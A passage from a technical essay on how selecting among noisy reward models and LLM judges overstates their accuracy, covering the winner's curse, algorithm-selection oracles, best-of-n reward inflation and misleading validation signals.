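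κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the figure for equal options and errors of standard deviation 1, so 0.85 for three options and 1.03 for four.

When s is zero, the formula reduces to κ × e, the result for equal options. With four evaluators and 100 test questions, e is about 4.3 points, and the gap is 4.5 points if the evaluators are equally good. The gap falls to 3.2 points if their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and to 1.8 points if that standard deviation is 10 points.

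Extra labels also shrink the gap more when the evaluators differ in true quality. Collecting four times as many labels halves e. This halves the gap if the evaluators are equally good, but cuts it to about a quarter if s is much larger than e.

The effect must have been small for the best single model in Wu and Lu's replay. With 2,939 pairs, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points, so if all four models had been equally good, that model's score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. But it beat a random choice by about three points, so the models clearly weren't equally good, and the excess was probably smaller.

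Hu and Tang's formula counts only individual errors, because a shared error can't decide the winner. If the 100 test questions happen to be unusually easy, all four reward models look better than they are, but their order stays the same. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) likewise proves that adding the same amount to every option's score leaves the bias from selection unchanged. The easy questions still inflate the winner's measured accuracy, but they would have inflated it just as much if no one had chosen among the models.

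Smith and Winkler show how correlation between errors affects disappointment, using two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75% of the time, and the chooser then picks an overestimated one, so the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen option is overestimated half the time and underestimated half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If they always err in opposite directions, the chooser always picks the overestimated option, and the disappointment is the full amount.

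If the errors of every pair of evaluators have correlation ρ, the part of each evaluator's error that the others don't share has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of its total error. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce the 4.5-point gap to 3.2. Testing all evaluators on the same questions usually produces some positive correlation, because several evaluators tend to get the same hard questions wrong. A pool chosen for variety tends to have less correlated errors, and so a larger selection gap for the same number of labels.

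Hu and Tang also tested their formula on real language models. They scored every proposed instruction on 600 extra items, using some to pick a winner and the rest to measure how good it really was. With 16 items for selection, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average proposal was real, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of that share was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It overestimated the share where a few proposals were disastrously bad, because the normal distribution it assumes makes such proposals very rare. The test somewhat favors the formula because the formula's inputs came from the same data, and the options were instructions rather than evaluators. Still, it shows that the simple theory describes selection among noisy language-model scores fairly well.

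### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea comes from oil exploration. In the early 1960s, the Atlantic Refining company won almost everything it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, then realised that it had overbid. Ed Capen, who worked there, told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the geologists then lowered their estimates of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and the research department cut the bids by about 30%, each without knowing what the others were doing. The company then bid so little that it bought nothing.

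Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their explanation in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971) and called the effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes it for a common-value auction, in which the object is worth the same to every bidder. Each oil company's experts estimate the value of a tract. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is likely to be one that overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modeled this argument mathematically and found that it holds well beyond oil leases.

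Evidence from real auctions is suggestive but disputed. At a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler also reports two studies of Gulf of Mexico leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions and found that the companies made a profit. But they found that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

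Experiments give clearer evidence because the experimenter knows the true value. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. So the highest of many guesses can be too high even when the typical guess is too low. The winner's curse was worse when the value was more uncertain and when there were more bidders.

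In an auction, bidders compete for one object, each knows only its own estimate, and a bidder that overestimates tends to pay more. A router, by contrast, sees every estimate and chooses alone among options with different true values. Thaler distinguishes a winner that loses money from one that merely gets less than it expected, and only the second outcome carries over to the router. A company that lowers its bid may also lose the auction to a rival, whereas a router that subtracts five points from every evaluator's estimate still picks the same evaluator, with a more realistic estimate of that evaluator's accuracy.

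Brown (1974) applied the argument to choices within a single firm. If managers consider many investment projects and fund only a few, the funded projects tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections for all the projects are unbiased. Harrison and March (1984) extended this to any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives and called the result postdecision surprise. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring a new professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its choice will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations. Smith and Winkler introduced the term "optimizer's curse" in 2006, when the idea was more than 30 years old, and argued that decision analysts still didn't appreciate it.

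### Is the best-looking option still the best choice?

A chooser who knows only the estimates can't do better than to take the option with the highest one, even though that estimate tends to be too high. With true values spaced 1.0 apart, this finds the best option 73% of the time. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues similarly that the curse makes a naive estimate too optimistic but doesn't mean the chooser decides badly.

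Berman and colleagues' simulations support this. The simulations compared several corrections for selection with choosing the treatment that had the highest average in the experiment. Some corrections gave better estimates of the winner's value, but whenever the treatments truly differed, choosing the highest raw average gave the lowest regret.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the chooser has no prior reason to favour one option, a sensible correction moves every estimate towards the same average by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. If one estimate is much noisier than another, the correction should move it by a larger proportion, and the order can change.

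Suppose reward models of a certain kind average 75% accuracy on maths, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer tests model A on 400 questions and measures 80%. Model B is new, and the developer has only 20 labelled questions for it, of which it gets 17 right, or 85%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 20 |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 85% |
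| Standard deviation of the error | 2.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Share of the lead over 75% likely to be real | 84% | 21% |
| Best estimate of true accuracy | 79.2% | 77.1% |

The share in the fourth row is s² / (s² + e²), where s = 5 and e comes from the row above. Model B looks five points better but is probably about two points worse. A router that picks Model B because of this error is probably using the weaker evaluator and overrating it by about eight points.

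Noisy measurement also makes an agent more likely to pick a weak evaluator. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 75% has about a 23% chance of scoring above 80% on 20 questions, but only about a 1% chance on 400. If a pool contains many evaluators tested on only a few questions, one of them will often have the highest measured accuracy.

In *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, Rasmusen (1992) worked out how much better a new option must look before it is worth adopting. In one example, a firm's present policy is known to be worth 100. New policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the staff's estimates have the same standard deviation. The firm should then adopt a new policy only if its estimate is above 110. If the errors have a standard deviation of 40, the threshold rises to 171. The firm needs no extra margin if the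 value of the present policy is equally uncertain. If new policies are better than the present one on average, the threshold falls below the present policy's value, so a noisy estimate isn't always a reason for caution.

Routers often face unequal noise, because a pool may include new evaluators and some subjects have few labelled examples. LASeR's bonus for seldom-tried reward models seems to contradict Rasmusen's advice, but that advice assumes the firm must keep its new policy for a whole period. Rasmusen notes that trying uncertain options can make sense when the firm can learn quickly and change its mind. LASeR can switch reward models at the next batch, so an unlucky trial does little harm and improves the estimate. A developer who picks an evaluator once and then trains a policy against it for weeks has no such chance to correct the choice.

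## Does choosing item by item make the error larger?

A router that chooses an evaluator separately for each kind of item has fewer labels behind each choice, so the reliability estimates it compares are noisier. Suppose a developer has 400 labelled items, 25 from each of 16 kinds, such as geometry problems, short stories and legal questions. A router that picks one evaluator for everything can use all 400 labels, but one that picks separately for geometry has only 25 for that choice, unless it also uses evidence from other kinds.

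Suppose four evaluators each have a true accuracy of 80% on every kind of item, and their errors are independent. As with the four equal evaluators earlier, the highest measured accuracy is on average about 1.03 standard errors above the true 80%, where the standard error is the standard deviation of one evaluator's measured accuracy.

| | One choice for all items | One choice per kind |
|---|---|---|
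| Labels behind each choice | 400 | 25 |
| Standard error | 2 points | 8 points |
| Winner's measured accuracy, on average | 82% | 88% |
| Winner's true accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Each kind has only a sixteenth of the labels, which makes the selection gap four times as large. The 16 local errors don't cancel out when the developer averages over all kinds, because each winner's estimate tends to be too high. A developer who compared the two designs on the validation data would see accuracy rise from 82% to 88% after switching to local choice, and none of that gain would be real.

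### When local choice wins anyway

Routing can't help in that example because the evaluators are equally good at everything. Suppose instead that each evaluator's true accuracy varies from kind to kind around 80%, with a standard deviation of s, and that no evaluator is better overall. One choice for all items still gives 80%. For local choice with 25 labels per kind, the normal model behind Hu and Tang's formula gives these averages:

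| s | Winner's measured accuracy | Winner's true accuracy | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 88.2% | 80.0% | 8.2 points |
| 2 points | 88.5% | 80.5% | 8.0 points |
| 5 points | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 points |
| 10 points | 93.2% | 88.0% | 5.2 points |

Choosing an evaluator for each item overstates accuracy by much more than choosing one for all items, but it is still better whenever the evaluators have different strengths. When s is 10 points, the developer expects to gain thirteen points of accuracy but gains eight.

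Choosing an evaluator separately for each kind of item can be less accurate than making a single choice when one evaluator is better overall. If evaluator A is right 82% of the time on every kind of item and evaluator B 78%, a router with 25 labels per kind will pick B for about 36% of kinds, which lowers accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points compared with always using A. A single choice based on all 400 labels would pick B only about 8% of the time.

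The local router can do better here only if A's lead varies between kinds. Under the same normal model, if the lead averages four points, its standard deviation across kinds must be about seven points for the local router to break even. With 400 labels for each kind, a standard deviation of just under four points is enough.

### The virtual best solver

The closest measurement of this illusory gain comes from research on algorithm selection, in which a program chooses a solver for each problem. The problems were SAT instances, logical formulas for which a solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy the formula or show that none exist. Different solvers suit different formulas, so researchers want to know how much time a perfect selector, called the virtual best solver, would save. They usually estimate its performance by running every solver once on each instance and keeping the fastest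 time.

*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this estimate is too optimistic when solvers make random choices. Such a solver can be quick on one run and slow on the next, so the fastest recorded time is partly luck. The paper's example uses several copies of one solver, whose running times follow an exponential distribution. If the average time is 700 seconds, the fastest of n independent runs takes 700/n seconds on average. Ten copies would therefore appear to cut the time to 70 seconds, although choosing among identical solvers can't save any time.

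For their main experiment, they ran 21 randomised solvers on 50 instances from the "random" track of the SAT competitions. Each solver ran 50 times on each instance, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. A run that failed to finish counted as 50,000 seconds.

| How the solver is chosen | Average penalised time |
|---|---|
| The best single solver for all instances | 21,350 seconds |
| For each instance, the solver with the best average over 50 runs | 8,367 seconds |
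| For each instance, the fastest of one run per solver | 5,961 seconds |

Choosing a solver for each instance cut the penalised time by about 61%. The usual method put the saving at 15,389 seconds when it was 12,983, so about 15% of the apparent benefit was luck. Even the lower figure may be slightly optimistic, because the same 50 runs were used both to pick each solver and to measure its time.

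Cameron and colleagues then varied the number of solvers in the pool. The bias tended to be greater in larger pools, but it depended heavily on which solvers they contained. Averaging several runs of each solver before picking the fastest reduced the bias. They also note that one randomised solver is enough to cause the bias if the pool contains at least one other solver. Little bias was possible on formulas from industrial applications, where randomised solvers were the fastest on only 4% of instances.

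Running times favour choosing item by item because solvers can differ greatly in speed. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, report that the virtual best solver was 10 to 413 times faster than the best single solver on the 2015 tasks, excluding instances that no solver finished. On the three 2017 tasks that scored solution quality, it was better by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.7. Evaluator accuracy is more like these quality scores. An improvement from 80% to 90% is a factor of 1.125, and a difference of that size can easily arise by chance when accuracy is measured on a few dozen labels.

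The figure of 5,961 seconds is valid for a computer that runs all 21 solvers at once and stops when the first one finishes. Stopping there works because a finished solver has an answer. But running every evaluator on a pair of responses gives conflicting verdicts, with no sign of which one is right.

### What does an oracle router measure?

Routing research uses an equivalent yardstick, the oracle router, which counts an item as solved if any member of the pool got it right. When the pool consists of evaluators that each pick the better of two responses, its score includes lucky guesses. If K evaluators flip independent coins, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. The oracle scores 75% with two coin-flippers, 94% with four and 99.9% with ten, but no real router could do better than 50% with any of these pools.

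Wu and Lu kept only pairs that at least one of four reward models got right, and this filter has the same problem. If four models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 94% of pairs. The gap between BayesianRouter and a perfect score may therefore be partly due to lucky guesses that no router could have predicted.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates two quantities that can be confused in an oracle score. Let p_1, …, p_K be each model's chance of getting an item right. A router that must commit to one model before seeing its response can do no better than the largest p_j. The chance that at least one model is right is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_K) if the models' responses are independent. Otherwise it can be anywhere from the largest p_j to the sum of all the p_j, capped at 1.

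Two coin-flippers that always agree therefore have an oracle score of 50%, and two that always disagree have a score of 100%. Real evaluators can come close to always disagreeing. If one always prefers the longer response and another always prefers the shorter, then for any pair of unequal length one of the two is right, even if length is unrelated to quality.

Chen measured the difference between the two quantities for 11 small language models, using 30 responses from each model to each question. The chance that at least one model was right exceeded the best single commitment by 0.37 points on school maths, 3.54 on competition maths and 5.10 on graduate-level science. In a follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), Chen repeated the competition maths test with three larger or newer models. The best of these scored 96.1% alone. Picking the best model for each problem would have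 given 97.4%, and accepting a correct answer from any of the three would have given 98.0%.

The follow-up also shows that an oracle score based on one response per model can be unstable. The score ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 responses Chen used. Running the smallest model three times gave practically the same chance of at least one correct answer as running all three models once each, so much of the apparent benefit of a varied pool came from the extra attempts.

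A larger study found a bigger bias but also a bigger real gain. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 language models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. Most of the team work at Martian, a routing company, so they have an interest in showing that routing helps. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their estimates were:

| What counts as success | Accuracy |
|---|---|
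| The best single model | 35.8% |
| The best model for each item, corrected for selection | 49.1% |
| The best model for each item, by its average over the same ten runs | 53.6% |
| Any of the 21 models right, with one run each | 66.7% |

An oracle based on one run per model would appear to gain 31 points over the best single model, but a perfect router would gain about 13. Averaged over all 16 benchmarks, the apparent gain would be 9.3 points and the corrected gain 6.4. The corrected figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from ten runs, and in Fowler and colleagues' simulations the bias began to shrink predictably only after about 50 runs. In further simulations, the gain from perfect routing grew as the mix of topics became more varied. This fits the earlier calculation, in which local choice helped more when evaluators' strengths differed more between kinds of item.

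The bias can also affect choices other than which model to use. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) considers an oracle that picks, for each science problem, how many responses to include in a majority vote. The oracle scored 14 points higher than a single response for a Qwen model and 17 points higher for a Llama model. In a version with up to 32 responses, choosing on half of the samples and scoring on the other half lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 and 2.6 points, respectively.

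Most of these studies can detect luck by running a model again. That wouldn't work for a reward model, which normally gives the same response the same score every time but can still be right by accident. If it gives longer answers higher scores and the better answer happens to be longer, its correct verdict is weak evidence of how it will do on the next item of the same kind. Detecting this kind of luck requires testing the model on more labelled items.

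Errors in the labels also distort the oracle, in either direction. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared exact matching with language-model judges on the same responses. On general knowledge questions, the apparent gain from routing was 28.9 points with exact matching and 15.9 with judges. On medical questions, it was 40.4 points with exact matching and 50.7 with judges.

### Borrowing labels from similar items

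A router can estimate an evaluator's accuracy from labelled items that resemble the new one, so it doesn't need a separate tally for every kind of item. Pattern recognition researchers tried this with classifiers, which are programs that assign each item to a category, and called it dynamic classifier selection. In *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997) estimated each classifier's accuracy in a small region around the new item. The method compared well with other ways of combining classifiers on five datasets. *A study on the performances of dynamic classifier selection* (2005) also found it effective on five datasets.

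These regions can be very small. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2018) tested neighbourhoods of 3 to 15 labelled items. With seven neighbours, a classifier whose true accuracy is 80% gets all seven right 21% of the time. In a pool of four such classifiers with independent errors, at least one gets all seven right 61% of the time. A perfect local record is therefore weak evidence, but some methods rely on it. *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018) describes one such method, KNORA, which selects every classifier that made no mistakes in the neighbourhood.

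Souza and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which selection methods struggled to find a correct classifier, even though the pool contained at least one for every training item. They attribute this to a mismatch between the pool, which was built from the whole dataset, and the selector, which saw only a few neighbours. Lucky guesses probably contributed too. The procedure that built the pool keeps adding simple classifiers until each training item has one that labels it correctly, which guarantees a perfect oracle score but doesn't make any classifier reliable near that item.

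A wider neighbourhood reduces noise, but it adds error when the evaluator's accuracy differs across the items treated as similar. Suppose an evaluator is right on 80% of algebra questions, and a router estimates its accuracy on geometry from 25 geometry labels and 75 algebra labels. The algebra labels help only if the evaluator's true accuracy on geometry is close to 80%. Typical error here means root-mean-square error, which includes both noise and bias.

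| True accuracy on geometry | Typical error, geometry labels only | Typical error, all 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 70% | 9.2 points | 8.6 points |
| 60% | 9.8 points | 15.6 points |

Borrowing helps a lot when the two subjects differ by 5 points, makes little difference at 10 and does harm at 20. More algebra labels would not fix the 20-point case, because they would pull the estimate even closer to 80%.

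Wrongly treating items as similar does more harm when the router selects evaluators based on the resulting estimates. If it treats geometry items as similar to algebra items, it overestimates how well an evaluator that is good at algebra and poor at geometry will do on geometry, and is more likely to choose it there. So the router tends to favour evaluators whose strengths it has wrongly extended to the new item, as well as evaluators with lucky records.

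Researchers have tried to control both kinds of error. Didaci and Giacinto, in *Dynamic Classifier Selection by Adaptive k-Nearest-Neighbourhood Rule*, let the size and shape of the neighbourhood vary and found that suitable tuning could improve results. Kuncheva (2002), in *Switching between selection and fusion in combining classifiers*, used a statistical test to select a single classifier only in regions where one strongly dominated the others, and combined the classifiers everywhere else.

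Learned selectors borrow evidence in less obvious ways. Some fit a model that predicts each algorithm's performance from features of the problem, while others group the problems into clusters and find the best algorithm for each cluster. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2020) compared seven selectors on a scale where 0 matches the virtual best solver and 1 matches the best single solver. Most scores fell between 0 and 1, but some were higher, and one reached 1.58. A selector that scored above 1 did worse than running the best single solver every time, which an inflated virtual best solver can't explain.

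Routers for language models show a similar pattern. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many of them reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. More training data helped only modestly. The routers mostly learned which models are good at what in general, and had trouble predicting which model would succeed on a particular hard question. Some of the gap may be luck, since the oracle's choices are based on which responses turned out to be correct.

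No router beat the best single model in an out-of-distribution comparison in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026). Similarly, BayesianRouter's advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar pairs. The three routers in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* learned to make the same choice almost every time. A router that has learned only broad patterns is in effect making a few large choices, each based on many labels. Its selection gap should therefore be closer to the two points in the opening example than to the eight, but it also loses much of the benefit of choosing item by item.

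## When does an overrated evaluator inflate the reward?

A router can overrate the evaluator it picks and still pass on scores that are right on average, as in the first example of a selection gap. The next score is more likely to be too high only if the luck in the evaluator's record is connected to its error on the new response.

Labelled items that merely happened to suit an evaluator have no influence on how it misjudges a new response. In symbols, if the validation signals are independent of the errors b_j(x, y), then

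E[b_J] = Σ_j P(J = j) × E[b_j]

where E is the average over many repetitions and P(J = j) is how often the router picks evaluator j. The formula has no term for luck. Average inflation can still be positive if the router often picks an evaluator that scores generously, but that evaluator would be just as generous if a developer had picked it by name.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, made the same distinction for brain research. Analysing a selected part of the data is legitimate when the results are statistically independent of the selection criterion, but using the same data to select and to measure distorts the results. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this distortion by taking the highest of many noisy measurements and putting an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. The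 interval contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when only noise separated the options, and 89% of the time when one option clearly stood out.

### When the signal overlaps with the score

Independence fails completely if the router uses the scores to choose. For example, it might send one answer to four evaluators and keep the highest score. If the evaluators' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that score will be too high by 1.03 on average.

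Many designs fall between these extremes. Let c be the correlation between the luck in an evaluator's validation signal and its error on the response being scored, and let σ be the standard deviation of its score errors. For four equally good evaluators with independent normal errors, choosing the one with the best signal adds an average inflation of

1.03 × c × σ

Fresh validation data give c = 0, and choosing by the score gives c = 1. None of the router studies described earlier reports c.

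The correlation can be substantial even when the signal is agreement with correct labels. Suppose a developer has 25 labelled answers, 20 of them correct, and four judges that each have a 20% chance of misjudging any answer. The developer picks the judge with the highest accuracy on these answers and reports the share of them that it passed. Wrongly failing a correct answer lowers both a judge's accuracy and its pass rate. Because most of the answers are correct, a judge that makes few mistakes by luck also tends to have a high pass rate. With c at 0.6 and σ at 8 percentage points, the reported pass rate is about five points higher than the same judge would give on fresh answers of the same kind. If half of the answers were correct, c would be about zero.

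Confidence is another risky signal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a judge's confidence with its results on 490 pairs of responses. One measure of confidence was the probability that the judge's language model gave to the answer "A" rather than "B". On pairs where this probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability was more accurate. The stated probabilities in the top group averaged 0.88, against an actual rate of 76%. A training system that used the first measure as the reward for A would inflate the reward by an average of 0.37 on the pairs above 0.8. A router that always picked the most confident judge would probably favour such cases.

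Confidence can still help a router decide which items need a better evaluator. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg sent a quarter of them to a stand-in for the true standard. Choosing those prompts by the width of the judge's stated 95% intervals captured 26% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 5% when choosing by the gap between the two highest scores. The widths were useful even though the intervals were too narrow, containing the reference value only 74% of the time.

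### Picking the response by its score

Best-of-n inflates the reward even when the validation data are fresh, because the evaluator's errors influence which response is chosen. The selection gap affects how much inflation the developer expects.

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen evaluator adds an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of e, and both distributions are normal. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + e²). The highest of 16 normal draws is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77√(1 + e²). On average, a share 1/(1 + e²) of that lead is real, which gives

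true gain = 1.77 / √(1 + e²)

inflation = 1.77e² / √(1 + e²)

Hu and Tang's formula follows from the same algebra, applied to evaluators instead of responses. The model also gives the probability that the evaluator ranks two random responses correctly, 1/2 + arcsin(1/√(1 + e²))/π, which relates e to the accuracy that a router estimates.

| Score error e | Pairs ranked correctly | Winning score | True gain | Inflation |
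|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.98 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.96 | 0.79 | 3.17 |

If the validation estimate of e is 0.5 but the true value is 1, the selection gap is ten percentage points of accuracy. The developer expects a gain of 1.58 but gets 1.25, about a fifth less. Inflation is 1.25, about three times the expected 0.40.

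Not all of that inflation comes from choosing an evaluator. If every evaluator in the pool has e = 1, best-of-16 inflates the score by 1.25 whichever one the router picks, and the selection gap's only effect is to hide this inflation from the developer. If the pool also contains an evaluator with e = 0.5, picking one with e = 1 instead lowers the true gain by 0.33 and raises inflation by 0.85.

The gap also makes corrections to the score too small. A developer who believes that e is 0.5 will treat 80% of the winner's lead as real. The winning score averages 2.50, so the corrected estimate averages 2.00, which is still 0.75 above the true gain.

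Choosing an evaluator for each kind of item also makes the forecast worse here. In the earlier example with equally good evaluators, the measured accuracy was 88% when choosing one for each kind of item and 82% when choosing a single evaluator for all items. With those accuracies, the best-of-16 model gives expected gains of 1.65 and 1.49, while the true gain is 1.43 in both cases.

This kind of selection can happen with only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change that actually lowers quality by e, where the measurement of its effect has a normally distributed error with standard deviation e. The measurement is unbiased, but if the system accepts the change only when it appears to help, the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53e on average. Keeping a single response only if its score passes a threshold inflates scores in the same way.

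### What if the errors are not normal?

When errors are normally distributed, an inflated score still comes with a real gain in quality, which keeps growing as the policy writes more responses. Other kinds of error can eliminate that gain. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the case where true quality has a limited range and the number of responses grows without limit.

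| Error in the score | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| Normal | approaches the best available |
| Laplace, with more large errors than a normal distribution | rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, with occasional enormous errors | returns to that of a random response |
| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | can fall below that of a random response |

What an extremely high score indicates about a response depends on what most likely caused it. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, such a score is more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent response, so it carries almost no information about quality. If errors vary most for bad responses, the highest scores tend to go to bad responses.

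Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem because they cover the full range of scores, while best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring response. When it picks from 64 responses, its choice is in the top 1% of scores about half the time. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where quality eventually fell, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Picking the response that the Starling-7B reward model scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking one at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure based on the top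 scores at predicting where limiting the number of responses would help. Accuracy is therefore a useful warning sign in practice, though it can't rule out a failure among the highest scores.

### When the signal measures the wrong thing

A validation signal can mislead even when chance plays no part. If it measures something other than the skill the system needs, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

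A common example is the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores across all prompts and responses. Suppose a simple prompt has two responses worth 8 and 9, and a hard prompt has two worth 2 and 3. A judge gives the first pair 9 and 8, and the second pair 3 and 2. The overall correlation is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores responses to the simple prompt higher than responses to the hard one. But it picks the worse response for both prompts. Best-of-n needs within-prompt agreement, meaning agreement about which responses to the same prompt are better.

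Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 100. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest judge score captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would give over a random one.

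Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. These differences raise the overall correlation but don't help with choosing between responses to the same prompt. Under the normal model used for best-of-16, a judge captures a share of a perfect judge's gain equal to its within-prompt correlation, which would be 27% here. Ties probably explain part of the remaining shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses the same score 67% of the time, so the choice was often random.

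Asking the judge to compare responses directly reduced the ties and, on 7,000 pairs, raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%. But in a smaller test with four responses per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% by scoring each response and 12% by comparing every pair.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
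|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation overstated how useful every judge was, but it ranked the five correctly. A router that used it here would have picked the best judge and overestimated its usefulness. With only five judges, this is weak evidence that the ranking would usually be correct.

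The choice of validation items can cause the same error. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar responses. A policy that writes 16 responses to one prompt will mostly produce similar ones, so a validation set full of obvious failures makes the judge look more reliable for best-of-n than it is.

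A router can also pick an evaluator that inflates the reward when its validation outputs are poorly matched to the policy's responses. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that language-model judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Suppose a lenient judge recognises 96% of valid outputs and 25% of invalid ones, while a stricter judge is right about 85% of both kinds. If 90% of the validation outputs are valid, the lenient judge scores 89% and the stricter one 85%, so the router picks the lenient judge. On harder prompts, where only half of the policy's responses are valid, the lenient judge passes about 86% of them, while the stricter judge would pass the correct share, 50%. More labels from the original source would make the router more certain of the wrong choice.

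Repeating a test doesn't reveal this kind of error either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges that gave nearly the same results when run again but had a strong bias linked to the order of the two responses. It also found that a judge's rank could shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

Testing judges separately on each kind of item helps only if the router can identify the kind of each new item. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserted single errors into records of AI research agents' work and counted how often a judge scored the original higher. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 53% of tool-use errors and 19% of reasoning errors, while GPT-OSS-120B did so for 27% and 46%. The kind of error in a new record is unknown, so a router can't simply look up the better judge.

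### Choosing among 32 judges

An experiment in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows how the choice of signal affects the errors that remain. Workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. By this standard, 61.1% were acceptable. Estimates of this share from 32 judge configurations, which combined different models, prompts and training, ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

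Lyu and Thompson split the 515 tasks in half at random, chose a configuration on one half and tested it on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times with several criteria. Mean bias is the absolute difference between the judge's average score and the workers' average score.

| Criterion used to choose | Error in acceptable share | Mean bias | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pairs ranked correctly | 10.5 points | 0.66 | 65.7% |
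| Smallest error in acceptable share | 5.8 points | 0.53 | 63.9% |
| Smallest mean bias | 17.3 points | 0.12 | 54.6% |

Each criterion did best on the quantity it targeted. Choosing by acceptable share cut the error in that share by almost half and lowered ranking accuracy by only 1.8 points. Choosing by mean bias gave the worst result on both other measures. It led to the same GPT-OSS configuration every time. That configuration's average score was close to the workers', but its scores were bunched near the threshold, and it rated 78.4% of responses acceptable.

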